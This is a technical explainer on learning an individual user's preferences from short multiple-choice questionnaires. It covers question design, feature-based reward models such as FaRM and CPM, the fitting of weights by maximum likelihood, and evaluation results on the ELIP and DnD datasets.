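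Thonet and colleagues removed similar contexts for DnD to keep near-copies of the fitting questions out of the test, where they would have inflated the results. Their filter can miss duplicates in a questionnaire because it compares the wording of the situations, not the options. A question about bridges and a question about taxes would easily pass it, but if the funny option is also the simple one in both, they are duplicates as far as the user's weights are concerned. To find these duplicates, the developer has to score the options on each feature and look at the joint terms.

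### Planning the options

GPT-4o did not write ELIP's responses to match particular combinations of the three dimensions. On civil engineering, it produced a formal answer with technical language and a playful one with easy words, as people usually do. Unless instructed otherwise, a language model will probably keep pairing these qualities, and the resulting questionnaire will have the problem in the example.

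A developer can avoid this by choosing the combinations of feature scores first. With two features and four options, each option can have a different combination of low and high scores. If low is 1 and high is 5, the variance of each feature is 4, the joint term is zero and the determinant is 16. This single question does better than the pair in the last row of the table, and the user reads four responses instead of six.

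Four options are even enough for ELIP's three dimensions:

| Option | Expertise | Length | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For a child | Concise | Funny |
| 2 | For a child | Detailed | Impersonal |
| 3 | For experts | Concise | Impersonal |
| 4 | For experts | Detailed | Funny |

In any two columns, each of the four possible pairs occurs exactly once, so all the joint terms are zero. Statisticians call this a fractional factorial design. The next question can use the other four combinations. If the questions keep alternating between the two sets, every ELIP user would find a response that suits them perfectly in half of them. Alternating also helps with users whose tastes aren't a simple sum of separate preferences, such as someone who enjoys jokes in short answers but finds them tiresome in long ones. With only one set, such a taste could be mistaken for a preference about expertise.

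Some combinations, such as expert and funny, are harder to write than others. An expert, funny definition of civil engineering might be "applied statics, practiced on objects large enough to make the news if the forces don't balance". A language model may not get this right on the first attempt, so it helps to score every option and rewrite those that miss their target.

### Optimal experimental design

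Planning the questions by hand becomes difficult with 20 features, many of which are related. A program can instead search for the most informative set of questions, an approach called optimal experimental design. Schacht and colleagues developed a version for people choosing among AI-generated images.

Their program builds the instructions for an image in six steps. It starts with a subject, such as "a photo of a gate", and adds phrases for ambience, style, composition, lighting and detail. At each step, the user sees four images, each made from a different set of instructions, and picks one, so one round yields six picks. CLIP, a model that represents text and images as lists of numbers, turns each set of instructions into 768 numbers, and the user has one weight for each number.

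The information in a question depends on the pick probabilities, which depend on the user's weights, and these are unknown until the user has answered. Schacht and colleagues therefore treat all K options as equally likely, as in the example above. They point out that this is the correct average for two options if the developer has no idea which way the user leans, and a reasonable approximation for more options if they are diverse. However, it overstates the information in questions with extreme options. With two options, the information is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when both are equally likely. If the options are four points apart on humor and the user's weight is 0.5, the funnier one has a probability of 0.88 and the true figure is 0.10.

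The program also needs a single number to maximize, and there are several ways to get one from the matrix:

- **The D-criterion** maximizes the determinant.
- **The A-criterion** minimizes the sum of the squared standard errors. In the table of two-question sets, this sum is 60 for the first question alone, 30 with a similar question added and 1.07 with the reverse one.
- **The V-criterion** minimizes the error in particular combinations of weights that the developer cares about. In their main experiments, Schacht and colleagues chose the combinations that decide between two phrases of the same kind, such as two styles of lighting, because the aim was to rank such phrases correctly.

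There are far too many possible questions to check one by one. Instead of choosing individual questions, the program chooses how often each of four instruction writers should use each phrase. This search has no local peaks lower than the best solution, so a standard procedure, the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, is guaranteed to approach that solution. With about 5,000 phrases, the search took ten minutes on one graphics processor. The questions are fixed before the user answers anything, although the paper also describes an adaptive version that recalculates them between batches.

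Schacht and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated weights is at most a constant times the inverse of the information. This justifies maximizing information, but the constant can be large. It equals 1/(1 − r)⁴, where r is between 0 and 1 and depends on the problem, so at r = 0.5 the constant is 16.

In their first experiment, they simulated the user's choices with a formula. They set the user's true weights to the CLIP embedding of a sentence, such as one about warm colors and bright sunshine, and compared the estimated weights with the true ones after 10 to 110 rounds. Over 25 runs, the designed questions gave better estimates than random ones. They also did better for simulated users with medieval and technological tastes.

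The second experiment used GPT-4.1-mini as the user. The researchers told it which of ten styles to prefer and showed it four images at a time. After 50 rounds of six picks, they used the estimated weights to predict its choices in ten further rounds, where guessing would be right 25% of the time:

| Style | Designed questions | Random questions | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberpunk | 81.1% | 52.8% | +28.3 |
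| Ancient | 71.7% | 48.9% | +22.8 |
| Watercolor | 61.7% | 39.4% | +22.2 |
| Futuristic | 77.2% | 57.2% | +20.0 |
| Medieval | 66.7% | 50.6% | +16.1 |
| Sunny | 48.9% | 35.0% | +13.9 |
| Minimalist | 53.9% | 45.6% | +8.3 |
| Noir | 47.2% | 51.7% | −4.4 |
| Landscape | 51.1% | 61.7% | −10.6 |
| Forest | 45.0% | 67.8% | −22.8 |
| Average | 60.4% | 51.1% | +9.4 |

The average gain looks substantial, but it could be luck, since there were only ten styles and the results varied so much between them that the standard error is about 5 points. Each method was also tested on its own kind of question, designed or random, because its test rounds came from the same 60 rounds as its training data. If the designed questions had more distinct options, their answers may have been easier to predict. The first experiment avoided this problem by testing both methods on the same kind of new image instructions,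 but its user followed the choice model perfectly.

The results with less data are more relevant to a short questionnaire. As the number of rounds fell from 50 to 10, accuracy stayed near 60% with designed questions but declined with random ones. Ten rounds require 60 picks, which is within the limit of PPALLI, while the 300 picks in 50 rounds far exceed it.

The study included only one human, who liked green, natural scenes. The paper shows sample images for this person but reports no accuracy. The researchers also didn't test the method on written answers. In another experiment, they let four small language models write the image instructions freely and trained them to maximize the determinant. The instructions formed four separate clusters, one for each model. So informative options differ a lot from each other, which is likely to hold for text as well.

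A developer with written questions can use a simpler version of this method that needs no answers from users. They could write 200 questions, have a language model score every option on every feature, and calculate each question's matrix assuming users are equally likely to pick each option. Then they add one question at a time, choosing the one that increases the determinant the most. The determinant is zero until the questions cover all the features, so they need to start with a small positive number on the diagonal of the matrix, as Schacht and colleagues also do.

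### How many questions to ask

Thonet and colleagues tested the effect of questionnaire length by fitting their method to the picks on 8, 16, 32 or all of the training contexts (64 on DnD and 50 on ELIP). They measured how often the fitted scores predicted a simulated user's choice on held-out contexts. They compared their reward model, FaRM, which has one weight per feature, to a conventional reward model made by fine-tuning a whole language model.

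With all the training contexts, FaRM was right 76% of the time on ELIP and 68% on DnD, compared with 72% and 62% for the conventional model. FaRM was more accurate at every questionnaire length, and its accuracy on ELIP remained high with only 16 contexts. The researchers also used the shorter questionnaires to adapt a language model with FaST, their full method, and report that its responses still scored well on both datasets with 16 contexts.

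For a developer, asking 16 questions instead of 50 would be a big improvement, because it would cut the reading time from 25 minutes to 8. But the result is weak evidence of how many answers real people must give, because ELIP's users are easy to tell apart. Identifying one of eight profiles takes three bits, and a pick among K options carries at most log₂ K bits. In principle, two ELIP questions could be enough, and 16 can carry up to 32 bits. The ten DnD characters need only 3.3 bits. A real population has many more than eight kinds of taste, and the differences between them are smaller.

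Actual picks provide much less information than the maximum. Fukuda and Inoue (2026), in *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, use a formula that shows why. The expected information from an answer is the uncertainty about the answer beforehand, minus the uncertainty that would remain even if the developer knew the user's taste. The first term is at most log₂ K, and the second is zero only if taste completely determines every pick. For the user in the running example, who picks the three options with probabilities of 0.63, 0.09 and 0.28, the second term is 1.26 bits, out of a maximum of 1.58. If all users were this unpredictable, an answer would provide at most 0.33 bits, and identifying one of eight profiles would take at least ten questions.

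Standard errors are a more practical guide to length, because a developer can estimate them before anyone answers. Suppose each question offers all four combinations of low and high humor and technical detail, and the user's weights are 0.5 for humor and −0.3 for technical detail. The standard error of the humor weight is about 0.19 after 16 questions and 0.11 after 50. Halving the error takes four times as many questions. The first 16 answers show that this user likes humor, and the next 34 mostly refine the estimate of how much. With 20 features instead of two, each answer has to help estimate more weights, so the errors are larger.

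The best way to choose a length is to repeat the experiment of Thonet and colleagues with people. A pilot group answers a long version, and the developer fits the weights to the first 8, 16 and 32 answers and checks how well each fit predicts the rest. The pilot needs a fair number of participants because one person's results would be mostly noise. For one person with 25 held-out questions, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of almost 9 points. Averaging over 100 people reduces the standard error to less than 1 point.

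### Refusals, fatigue and careless answers

A question with more options can yield more information, but it also takes more reading. An answer can yield at most 0.50 bits per option read with two options, 0.53 with three, 0.50 with four and 0.38 with eight. By this measure, three or four options, as in DnD and ELIP, are about right.

People may also skip questions that look like too much work. Fukuda and Inoue account for refusals in their method for choosing questions, citing Barry Schwartz's book *The Paradox of Choice* (2004) for the claim that long lists of alternatives are a burden. They want to estimate what share of a population would pick each of several products, not one person's taste. Each question shows some of the products and asks which is best. The method multiplies a question's expected information by the probability that the respondent answers it, which it estimates from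 how many people have answered questions with the same number of options.

Suppose 95% of people answer a question with two options, 85% answer one with three, and 60% answer one with four. Each answer can reveal at most 1, 1.58 or 2 bits, respectively, so the most each question can reveal per person asked is 0.95, 1.35 or 1.2 bits on average. The question with three options is therefore the best choice, even though an answer to the one with four could reveal more.

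Fukuda and Inoue tested their method in a simulation with seven products and 100 questions. The table shows the squared error of the estimated shares:

| How the program chose questions | Squared error |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.0130 |
| By information alone | 0.0152 |
| By information and probability of an answer, checking every question | 0.0119 |
| By information and probability of an answer, checking about two thirds of the questions | 0.0117 |

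Choosing the questions by information alone was worse than choosing them at random. The paper doesn't report how much the errors varied between runs, so the exact ranking of the methods may be due to chance. The refusals were also simulated. Still, it would be unwise to maximize information without considering whether people will answer.

When users can't skip questions, a tired user is more likely to pick an answer without reading, and the choice model treats such picks as genuine. Questions designed to prevent ambiguous answers also limit the harm from careless ones. Suppose the user with weights of 0.5 and −0.3 answers 20% of the questions at random. If every question follows the first pattern in the example, where funny options are never technical, the estimated weights tend toward 0.61 and −0.06, and the developer would conclude that this user doesn't mind technical detail. If every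 question has all four combinations, the estimates tend toward 0.35 and −0.23. Both are too close to zero, but their signs and rough proportions are right, so the developer would still rank most responses correctly.

Extra questions don't help if users have stopped reading by the time they reach them. In the example, the gap between this user's scores for the first and third options is 0.8. If the developer asks 30 questions and the user reads them all, the typical error in the estimated gap is about 0.42. If the developer asks 50 and the user answers the last 20 at random, the questionnaire takes ten minutes longer and the typical error rises slightly, to 0.43. The estimate varies less from user to user, but it is too low by 0.28 on average.

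A developer can find out when people stop reading by giving each participant in a pilot the questions in a different order and checking whether answers to the same question become harder to predict when it appears late. The average time per question also helps, because two seconds is too short to read four responses.

Asking the same question twice is an unreliable way to check whether a user is paying attention. The user in the example would give the same answer both times with probability 0.48 when paying full attention, compared with 0.33 for someone clicking at random, so it would take many repeated questions to tell the two apart. A better check is a question with one option that plainly doesn't answer it, because an attentive user will avoid that option whatever their taste.

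The order of the options matters too. In the question on civil engineering, the playful response comes last. If a language model tends to write its responses in that order, from plain to playful, a user who always clicks the last option will appear to have a strong sense of humor. When Thonet and colleagues had a language model compare two responses, they swapped the order at random to avoid this kind of bias. A questionnaire for people should also randomize the order of its options.

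## Learning one user's preferences from the answers

Once a user has finished the questionnaire, the developer has about 50 picks and needs a reward model that can score responses the user has never seen. Thonet and colleagues designed FaRM, short for Feature-aware Reward Model, for this purpose. It works like the earlier example with humor and technical detail, except that it has 20 features. There are three steps:

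1. A large language model reads the questionnaire and proposes the features.
2. A small language model scores every option on every feature.
3. A program finds the 20 weights that best explain the user's picks.

Only the third step uses the user's answers.

### An earlier model with one set of weights for everyone

FaRM builds on the Compositional Preference Model (CPM), which Go, Kruszewski and colleagues developed for ordinary alignment in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023). They were unhappy with conventional reward models, which return a single unexplained number and can learn accidental patterns in their training data. They replaced the question "Is this a good response?" with 13 easier ones, such as whether the response is readable, factual or repetitive. A language model answered each with a number, and logistic regression, a standard statistical method, combined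 the numbers into one score.

In a test of CPM, a language model wrote 16 responses to each question, and CPM selected the best. Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, then compared the selected response with a random one from the same 16. On conversations with an AI assistant, CPM's choice won 74% of the time, while a conventional reward model's choice won 59%, although both were built on the same three-billion-parameter model. On questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, the figures were 58% and 56%, a difference well within the margin of error.

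In another experiment, more relevant to a short questionnaire, they trained two CPMs on separate sets of comparisons. The two gave similar scores when each was trained on more than 500 comparisons. Pairs of conventional reward models agreed much less, especially when they had little data. This is encouraging, but an ELIP user supplies only 150 comparisons for fitting (three from each of 50 picks), so it doesn't settle whether a questionnaire is long enough. One person's picks may also be more consistent than comparisons from a crowd.

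Three of CPM's five authors later worked on FaRM, which differs from it in several ways:

| | CPM | FaRM |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | One set for everyone | One set for each user |
| Features | 13 written by the researchers, plus length | 20 proposed by GPT-4o |
| Feature score | The number that the language model writes | An average over the possible numbers |
| Data | 20,000 pairs of responses from each dataset | 50 to 64 picks among three or four options |
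| Fitting | Logistic regression on pairs, with a penalty on large weights | The choice model for K options |

### Finding the features

Go and colleagues suggested that language models could discover the features as well as score them. Thonet and colleagues did this by putting all the training contexts and their options into one prompt, where a questionnaire with fewer than 100 questions easily fits. They asked GPT-4o for 20 different features that apply across the whole questionnaire. The prompt left out users' picks, so the features describe the responses and not any particular user. The same prompt worked for both datasets.

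For each feature, GPT-4o writes a question and describes the lowest and highest scores. The question for humor is "How much humor or playfulness is present in the explanation?", where 1 means completely serious and 5 means highly playful. Other ELIP features include technical jargon, visual imagery, analogies, precision and emotional engagement. For DnD, GPT-4o proposes features such as direct action, caution, stealth and empathy.

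Some ELIP features mainly reflect the topic. "Biological focus" may distinguish answers to a question about sleep, but all four responses to a question about civil engineering would presumably score 1. The developer therefore has to learn this feature's weight from the few questions where biology comes up.

A more serious problem is that the ELIP list has no feature for length, although half of the eight users want concise answers. (The diagram that introduces the method shows "brevity" as an example feature, but GPT-4o didn't propose it for ELIP.) The closest feature is precision, which GPT-4o defined as how "precise and detailed" the explanation is. This is good enough for user AAA, who wants simple, short answers and would probably dislike both qualities. But user BAA wants short expert answers, which should be precise without much detail, and a single weight can't favor one quality without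 the other.

A developer should therefore read the list before using it and add whatever is missing. Length is easy to add because a program can count the words. Go and colleagues included length in CPM and found that it helped on the Stack Exchange questions.

Language models can also propose far longer lists of features. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) describes a method that finds features automatically, without looking at anyone's preferences. The method did about as well as CPM with the same number of features and better with more. However, the test was on ordinary preference modeling, which has thousands of comparisons to fit instead of 50 picks from one user.

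### Scoring the options

The second step uses a small model, either Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or Microsoft's Phi-4-Mini-Instruct. The prompt contains a context, one option and the description of one feature, and ends with "Score:", so the next token (piece of text) the model produces should be a number from 1 to 5.

A language model doesn't produce a single number directly. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and FaRM uses these probabilities. Suppose that for one option's humor, the model gives "3" a probability of 0.40, "4" a probability of 0.55 and "5" the remaining 0.05. The humor score is then

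0.40 × 3 + 0.55 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 3.65.

Taking only the most likely number would give a score of 4. It would also give a 4 to another option for which the model assigns a probability of 0.90 to "4" and 0.10 to "5", even though the model rates it as funnier. Averaging gives that option 4.1, which keeps the difference. Small differences matter here because the questionnaire asks the user to choose between options that may be quite similar. Reading the score from the next token is also faster than having the model write a full answer and searching it for a number.

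Scoring each of ELIP's 400 options on 20 features produces 8,000 scores, and DnD's 387 options produce 7,740. The paper's published code, *naver/fast* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025), computes these scores once and copies them into every user's data. This saves time and ensures that an option provides exactly the same evidence about every user who picks it.

### Fitting the weights

The third step looks for the weights under which the user's actual picks are most probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. Suppose that in the earlier example with three options, the user picks A, which is funny but not technical. In the question with the reverse pattern, whose options score (4, 4), (2, 1) and (3, 2), they pick the first, which is both funny and technical. Here is how well three sets of weights explain these picks:

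| Weight for humor | Weight for technical detail | Probability of first pick | Probability of second pick | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.26 |

The user's first pick seemed to be partly due to a dislike of technical detail. After both picks, the best of the three explanations is that the user likes humor and doesn't care either way about technical detail.

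Trying out every set of 20 weights is impossible, so the program starts with all weights at zero and improves them step by step. It works with the logarithm of the probability, because adding up logarithms is easier than multiplying 50 small numbers. For one question, the choice model gives

log P(picked option) = score of picked option − log[exp(score of option 1) + … + exp(score of option K)].

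The program needs to know how this quantity changes when it raises the weight for humor slightly. Each option's score is a sum of features multiplied by weights, so the first term grows at a rate equal to the humor of the picked option. The second term grows at a rate equal to the average humor of all the options, with each option counted according to its pick probability. The slope is therefore

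slope for humor = humor of picked option − expected humor.

The same formula holds for every feature. If the user picks something funnier than the model expected, the weight for humor goes up.

At zero weights, options A, B and C are equally likely, so the expected scores are 3 for humor and 2.33 for technical detail. Option A has scores of 4 and 1, so the slopes are 4 − 3 = 1 and 1 − 2.33 = −1.33. Thonet and colleagues multiply the slopes by a step size of 0.1, so the new weights are 0.1 and −0.13. With these weights, A, B and C score 0.27, −0.33 and 0.03, and the probability of A rises from 0.33 to 0.43. The expected humor score rises to 3.19, so the next step is smaller and brings the probability of A to 0.50.

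Each additional question adds its slopes to the total. For the second question in the table, the slopes are 1 for humor and 1.67 for technical detail when the weights are zero. Adding the slopes from the first question gives totals of 2 for humor and 0.33 for technical detail, because the two picks agree about humor but mostly cancel out on technical detail.

When the slopes are all zero, the program has found the best weights. The total humor in the user's picks then equals the total the model predicts, and the same is true of the other 19 features.

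Step-by-step improvement can't get stuck on a low peak here, as it can in problems with several peaks. As the weight for humor rises, the model predicts funnier picks, so the slope falls. It falls at a rate equal to the variance of humor among the options, the same quantity that measured how informative a question is. A variance is never negative, so the slope never rises. This is true in every direction, including when several weights change at once, and adding up questions preserves it. Mathematicians call such a problem convex (strictly, the negative of the log probability is convex). Thonet and colleagues prove the same result using Hölder's inequality.

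Convexity means that the developer can start the fit from any point and needs to run it only once. The only exception is a direction in which the options don't vary within any question. For example, if all the options in every question score the same on biological focus, its weight stays at zero.

### When the weights grow without limit

Convexity rules out false peaks, but it doesn't guarantee that a peak exists. If the user's only pick is A, the program can always raise the probability of A by making the weights larger. After 500 steps, the weights for humor and technical detail would be about 2.2 and −2.4, and the probability of A would be 0.99 and would keep approaching 1 with more steps. The model would then predict this user's choice in a similar question with near certainty, based on a single answer.

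One contrary answer is enough to stop the weights from growing without limit. If the user later sees three options with the same scores as before and picks C instead of A, no set of weights can rank both A and C first, and very large weights would give one of the picks a probability near zero. But with many features and few answers, there may be no contradictions. Six ELIP picks give 18 comparisons between a chosen and a rejected option. Unless some comparisons duplicate each other, there is a set of 20 weights that ranks the chosen option first every time, even if the user clicked at random. The same is true of ten DnD picks, which give 20 comparisons.

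The usual remedy is regularization, which subtracts a penalty for large weights from the quantity the program maximizes. With a penalty of half the sum of the squared weights, the single pick of A gives weights of 0.41 and −0.48 and a probability of 0.66 for A. Using this penalty is equivalent to assuming, before the user answers anything, that each weight is probably between −1 and 1. A feature with little evidence keeps a weight near zero, while fifty consistent picks can easily overcome the penalty.

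Stopping early has a similar effect because the weights start at zero and take time to grow. Thonet and colleagues allow at most 500 steps and use a rather loose tolerance of 0.1 to decide when the fit has settled. They list no penalty among FaRM's settings, so early stopping may be all that keeps the weights small when there are few answers. It seems to have worked, since FaRM did better than the conventional reward model even with eight training contexts. But a developer would do better to add an explicit penalty, because relying on early stopping makes the result depend on the step size and the stopping rule, which have nothing to do with the user.

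Go and colleagues chose the penalty for CPM by cross-validation. They split the training data into five parts, fitted the model to four, checked its predictions on the fifth, and repeated this for each part. With 50 picks from one user, each check would cover only ten questions, which is too few to choose a penalty reliably. It makes more sense to average the results over all users in a pilot and use one penalty for everybody.

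Overconfident weights are sometimes harmless. Multiplying all of a user's weights by ten changes the probabilities but leaves the options in the same order. If the developer only needs to know which response the user would like best, the proportions between the weights matter more than their size. But overconfident weights can be harmful if the program fits a handful of answers perfectly by giving large weights to irrelevant features.

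### How well FaRM predicts new choices

Thonet and colleagues divided the contexts at random, with half for training, a quarter for validation and a quarter for testing, and averaged the results over five such divisions. The table shows how often each method predicted the simulated user's pick when it used Phi-4-Mini:

| Method | DnD, training | DnD, test | ELIP, training | ELIP, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
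| Guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Prompt with all the user's picks | 83.3% | 45.5% | 50.3% | 30.0% |
| The same, but describing the user first | 52.0% | 43.7% | 66.6% | 37.5% |
| Conventional reward model | 96.0% | 63.9% | 99.6% | 72.0% |
| Conventional reward model with LoRA | 73.4% | 60.2% | 81.7% | 71.4% |
| CPM | 72.7% | 66.5% | 77.3% | 72.8% |
| FaRM | 75.3% | 69.4% | 80.6% | 75.3% |

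(The accuracies given earlier for questionnaires of different lengths are slightly different because they average validation and test contexts.)

The conventional reward model clearly overfits. It has billions of adjustable numbers, enough to memorize nearly every pick in the training data, but it loses 28 points on new ELIP contexts and 32 on DnD. FaRM loses only 5 or 6. With 20 weights, it can't memorize 50 picks, so it has to find patterns that many of them share.

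LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a common way to limit overfitting. It leaves the original model unchanged and trains a much smaller set of additional numbers. LoRA reduced the gap between training and test accuracy but did not improve test accuracy, so having fewer adjustable numbers is evidently not enough on its own. FaRM also has the advantage that each of its numbers represents a quality people might care about.

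The prompting methods did surprisingly badly. The prompt already contains the answers to the training contexts, so for training accuracy the model only had to find the right line and repeat it. On ELIP it did this half the time. Thonet and colleagues suspect that small language models are bad at answering with the number of an option. This is a fair explanation of the low scores, and it means the experiment doesn't show how a large model would do with the same prompt.

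FaRM's lead is less certain than it looks in the table. When Llama-3.2-3B scored the features, FaRM's test accuracy on ELIP was 71.0%, compared with 70.9% for a conventional reward model built on Llama. On DnD, FaRM was ahead by only 1.3 points. FaRM's accuracy depends on its feature scores, and Phi-4-Mini seems to score these features more accurately. The number of picks is also small. Even if all 800 picks in ELIP were independent, an accuracy of 75% would have a standard error of 1.5 points, so the 2.5-point lead over CPM could partly be luck.

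It is also hard to know how much better any method could do. In the running example, the user picks A 63% of the time, so even a developer who knew the weights exactly would be wrong on more than a third of such questions. Similarly, if GPT-4o sometimes chose differently when asked the same question again for the same simulated user, no method could predict its picks perfectly. Thonet and colleagues don't measure how often its picks change.

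The table also has no method that uses one set of weights for all users, so we can't tell whether some of FaRM's accuracy comes from qualities that everyone likes. This is unlikely to matter much on ELIP, where for every user who wants jokes there is another who wants a cold, impersonal tone. On DnD, though, the ten characters may well agree about some actions, so a model of the average character might do quite well.

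Fitting the weights for all eight ELIP users took about seven seconds on an ordinary processor, while training conventional reward models for the same users took around 50 minutes on an A100, a powerful graphics processor. The seven seconds don't include computing the feature scores, which Thonet and colleagues had done beforehand on an A100. In use, FaRM is slower than a conventional reward model because it needs 20 scores for every new response, one for each feature, while a conventional model processes the response only once. Thonet and colleagues therefore use a small model for scoring.

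### Which parts of the method matter

To find out where the accuracy comes from, Thonet and colleagues changed one part of FaRM at a time. These are the results on test contexts:

| Version | DnD, Phi | ELIP, Phi | DnD, Llama | ELIP, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard FaRM | 69.4% | 75.3% | 63.9% | 71.0% |
| Only the likeliest feature score | 67.0% | 72.9% | 58.4% | 62.0% |
| Logistic regression on pairs | 68.1% | 75.2% | 63.2% | 69.9% |
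| Weights set to the average scores of the picks | 42.8% | 38.9% | 41.4% | 25.8% |
| A different set of 20 features | 66.7% | 73.3% | 62.9% | 70.8% |
| 40 features | 69.3% | 75.3% | 64.5% | 72.4% |

Averaging over the possible scores is the most useful of FaRM's changes to CPM. It adds 2.4 points on both datasets with Phi, and 5.5 and 9 points with Llama. Llama, the weaker scorer, may benefit more because it more often splits its probability between two scores, and the average preserves that split.

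Fitting whole choices instead of pairs makes little difference. CPM's method turns a pick of A into two comparisons, A against B and A against C, and treats them as if the user had made them separately. In the running example, this would give slopes of 1.5 and −2 at the first step from zero weights, instead of 1 and −1.33. Both slopes are 50% larger, so the first step has the same direction. The directions differ only later, once some options have become more likely than others.

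The simplest version skips the fitting and uses the average scores of the user's picks as the weights. If the picks average 3.8 for humor, the weight for humor is 3.8. This fails because all the scores are between 1 and 5, so the weights are too, and even a user who hates jargon gets a positive weight for it. To see what a user likes, the developer has to compare the picked options with the rejected ones. Subtracting the average score of all the options from that of the picks would largely fix the problem, and the result is proportional to the first step of the fitting.

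To produce the different set of features, GPT-4o read the training contexts from another of the random divisions. Thonet and colleagues describe the results as fairly stable, and the change was small compared with the differences between methods. Still, with Phi the new list lowered results by 2 to 3 points, about as much as dropping the averaged scores did. A developer could ask GPT-4o for several lists and keep the one that best predicts a pilot group's held-out picks.

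Going from 20 to 40 features hardly changed the results with Phi and helped slightly with Llama. This suggests that adding a few features by hand, such as length, would do little harm. But the test used all 50 or 64 training contexts, so 40 features may be too many for a shorter questionnaire.

### Reading the weights

One attraction of FaRM is that a person can read the result. Here are some of the weights for AAA, who wants child-friendly, concise and funny answers, and for Grog, the reckless barbarian in DnD:

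| AAA's feature | Weight | Grog's feature | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humorous tone | 0.41 | Risk assessment | 0.35 |
| Visual imagery | 0.40 | Physical exertion | 0.27 |
| Emotional engagement | 0.32 | Direct action | 0.26 |
| Metaphor and analogy | 0.31 | Combat preparedness | 0.26 |
| Scientific explanation | −0.19 | Caution | −0.18 |
| Educational tone | −0.24 | Self-preservation | −0.21 |
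| Precision | −0.27 | Investigating with magic | −0.22 |

AAA's weights fit the profile well, and the negative weight for precision may partly compensate for the lack of a feature for length. Most of Grog's weights make sense too, but his largest, for risk assessment, doesn't fit him at all. GPT-4o defined that feature as "evaluating or mitigating potential risks or dangers".

One explanation is that the small model scored the feature incorrectly. Charging at a sorcerer's tower is very dangerous, and a model that responds more to "risks or dangers" than to "evaluating or mitigating" might give it a high score. The feature would then measure danger, despite its label, and the weight would correctly reflect that Grog likes dangerous actions.

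The other explanation is that several features overlap. A careful action, such as checking the tower for traps, would normally score high on risk assessment, caution and self-preservation together. If it scores one point higher than another action on all three, Grog's total changes by

0.35 − 0.18 − 0.21 = −0.04.

So he is slightly less likely to choose the careful action, despite the large positive weight. A weight measures the effect of changing one feature while the others stay the same, but options in the questionnaire rarely differ in only one feature. When features overlap, many combinations of weights fit the picks almost equally well, and chance partly determines which one the program finds.

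This is a problem if the developer wants to change the weights by hand. If they thought the weight for risk assessment was a mistake and set it to zero, the effect of a careful action would change from −0.04 to −0.39, and Grog's model would become much more reckless. The safe way to remove a feature is to leave it out and refit the remaining weights.

A developer can test both explanations. To test for misreading, they can check whether the options that score highest for risk assessment are careful actions or dangerous ones. To test for overlap, they can calculate how strongly the features' scores correlate, or refit the weights without caution and self-preservation and see whether the risk assessment weight becomes negative.

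CPM has a similar puzzle. When Go and colleagues scored responses with one of their two language models, the largest weight, 0.42, was for a feature called "fail-to-consider-context". Taken literally, this means people prefer responses that ignore the context. In all three examples the paper shows from the other language model, the better response also scores higher on this feature. The feature's name is misleading, perhaps because a high score meant that the response did consider the context, or perhaps because the language models misunderstood the question.

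A feature with a large weight may also have little effect on the ranking. Go and colleagues rescaled the features to have the same spread, which makes their weights comparable, but FaRM's weights apply to the original scores from 1 to 5. If most options for Grog scored between 3 and 3.5 on risk assessment, a weight of 0.35 could change an option's total by less than 0.2. If scores for direct action ranged from 1 to 5, a weight of 0.26 could change the total by a full point. To see which features affect the ranking most, the developer can multiply each weight by the typical spread of its feature's scores within a question.

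The features on the list may not be the ones that matter to the user. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) raises this objection to another group of methods, which extract features from a language model's internals. These methods extract the features before using any data on preferences, so the features may have little to do with what people like. The objection also applies to FaRM, because GPT-4o isn't given any picks. The paper also points out that such methods typically use the same weights for every question. FaRM does too, so it can't represent tastes that change with the topic.

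Even an accurate weight reveals little about a user if it is close to the average. AAA's weight for visual imagery is 0.40, which would be unremarkable if the average user's were 0.35. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) separates what a whole population likes from what distinguishes each person, using a small set of scoring functions learned from many users. With FaRM, a developer can approximate this by subtracting the average weights of all users from each user's weights.

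Finally, some of the weights are mostly noise. Grog's weights are 0.003 for leadership and 0.01 for teamwork, and there is no reason to think that either differs from zero. Thonet and colleagues give no standard errors, but the developer can estimate them by drawing 64 of Grog's training picks at random, allowing repeats, fitting the weights again, and doing this a few hundred times. Fitting eight users takes seven seconds, so 200 repetitions for Grog alone would take about three minutes. His weight for risk assessment needs an explanation if it is positive in almost all of the repetitions, but not if it is negative in a third of them.

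## Using other people's answers

FaRM fits each user separately, so the thousandth user has to answer as many questions as the first. By then, the developer has a table of answers from a thousand users, with a row for each user and a column for each of the 50 questions. A program can use this table to detect which picks go together, without anyone naming a feature such as humor. For example, users who choose the joke about bridges may also choose the joke about taxes and avoid formal definitions. The program could even detect a preference for short answers, which was missing from GPT-4o's list for ELIP, because users who want brevity would keep choosing the same short options.

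Using earlier users' answers shortens the questionnaire for newcomers. Suppose that among earlier users, the weights for humor and technical detail both average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a correlation of −0.8. If a newcomer's first answers suggest a humor weight of about 0.5, the best guess for their technical detail weight is −0.8 × 0.5 = −0.4, give or take 0.3, before they have seen a question about it. CAPE also relies on such correlations.

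The guess is wrong for an engineer who enjoys both jokes and equations, and it stays wrong until the engineer's own answers outweigh it. Pooling therefore works only if the earlier users resemble the new one. A company that starts with students and later sells to doctors can't assume the same tastes go together. The developer also has to combine many people's answers, whereas FaRM can work with just one person's.

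### Learning the features from the answers

In the example above, someone had already named the features. A program can also learn them from the table. It looks for a small set of scoring functions, called a reward basis, and gives each user a weight for each function:

user's score for a response = w₁ × b₁(response) + … + w_B × b_B(response)

All users share the functions b₁ to b_B, but each user has their own weights w₁ to w_B. FaRM has the same form, with GPT-4o's 20 features as the functions. Here the program instead chooses the functions and the earlier users' weights together, to make everyone's picks as probable as possible.

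Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, did this in three steps:

1. An existing reward model converts each context and response into 4,096 numbers.
2. Each scoring function is a weighted sum of these numbers. The program learns the functions and the earlier users' weights from comparisons between pairs of responses.
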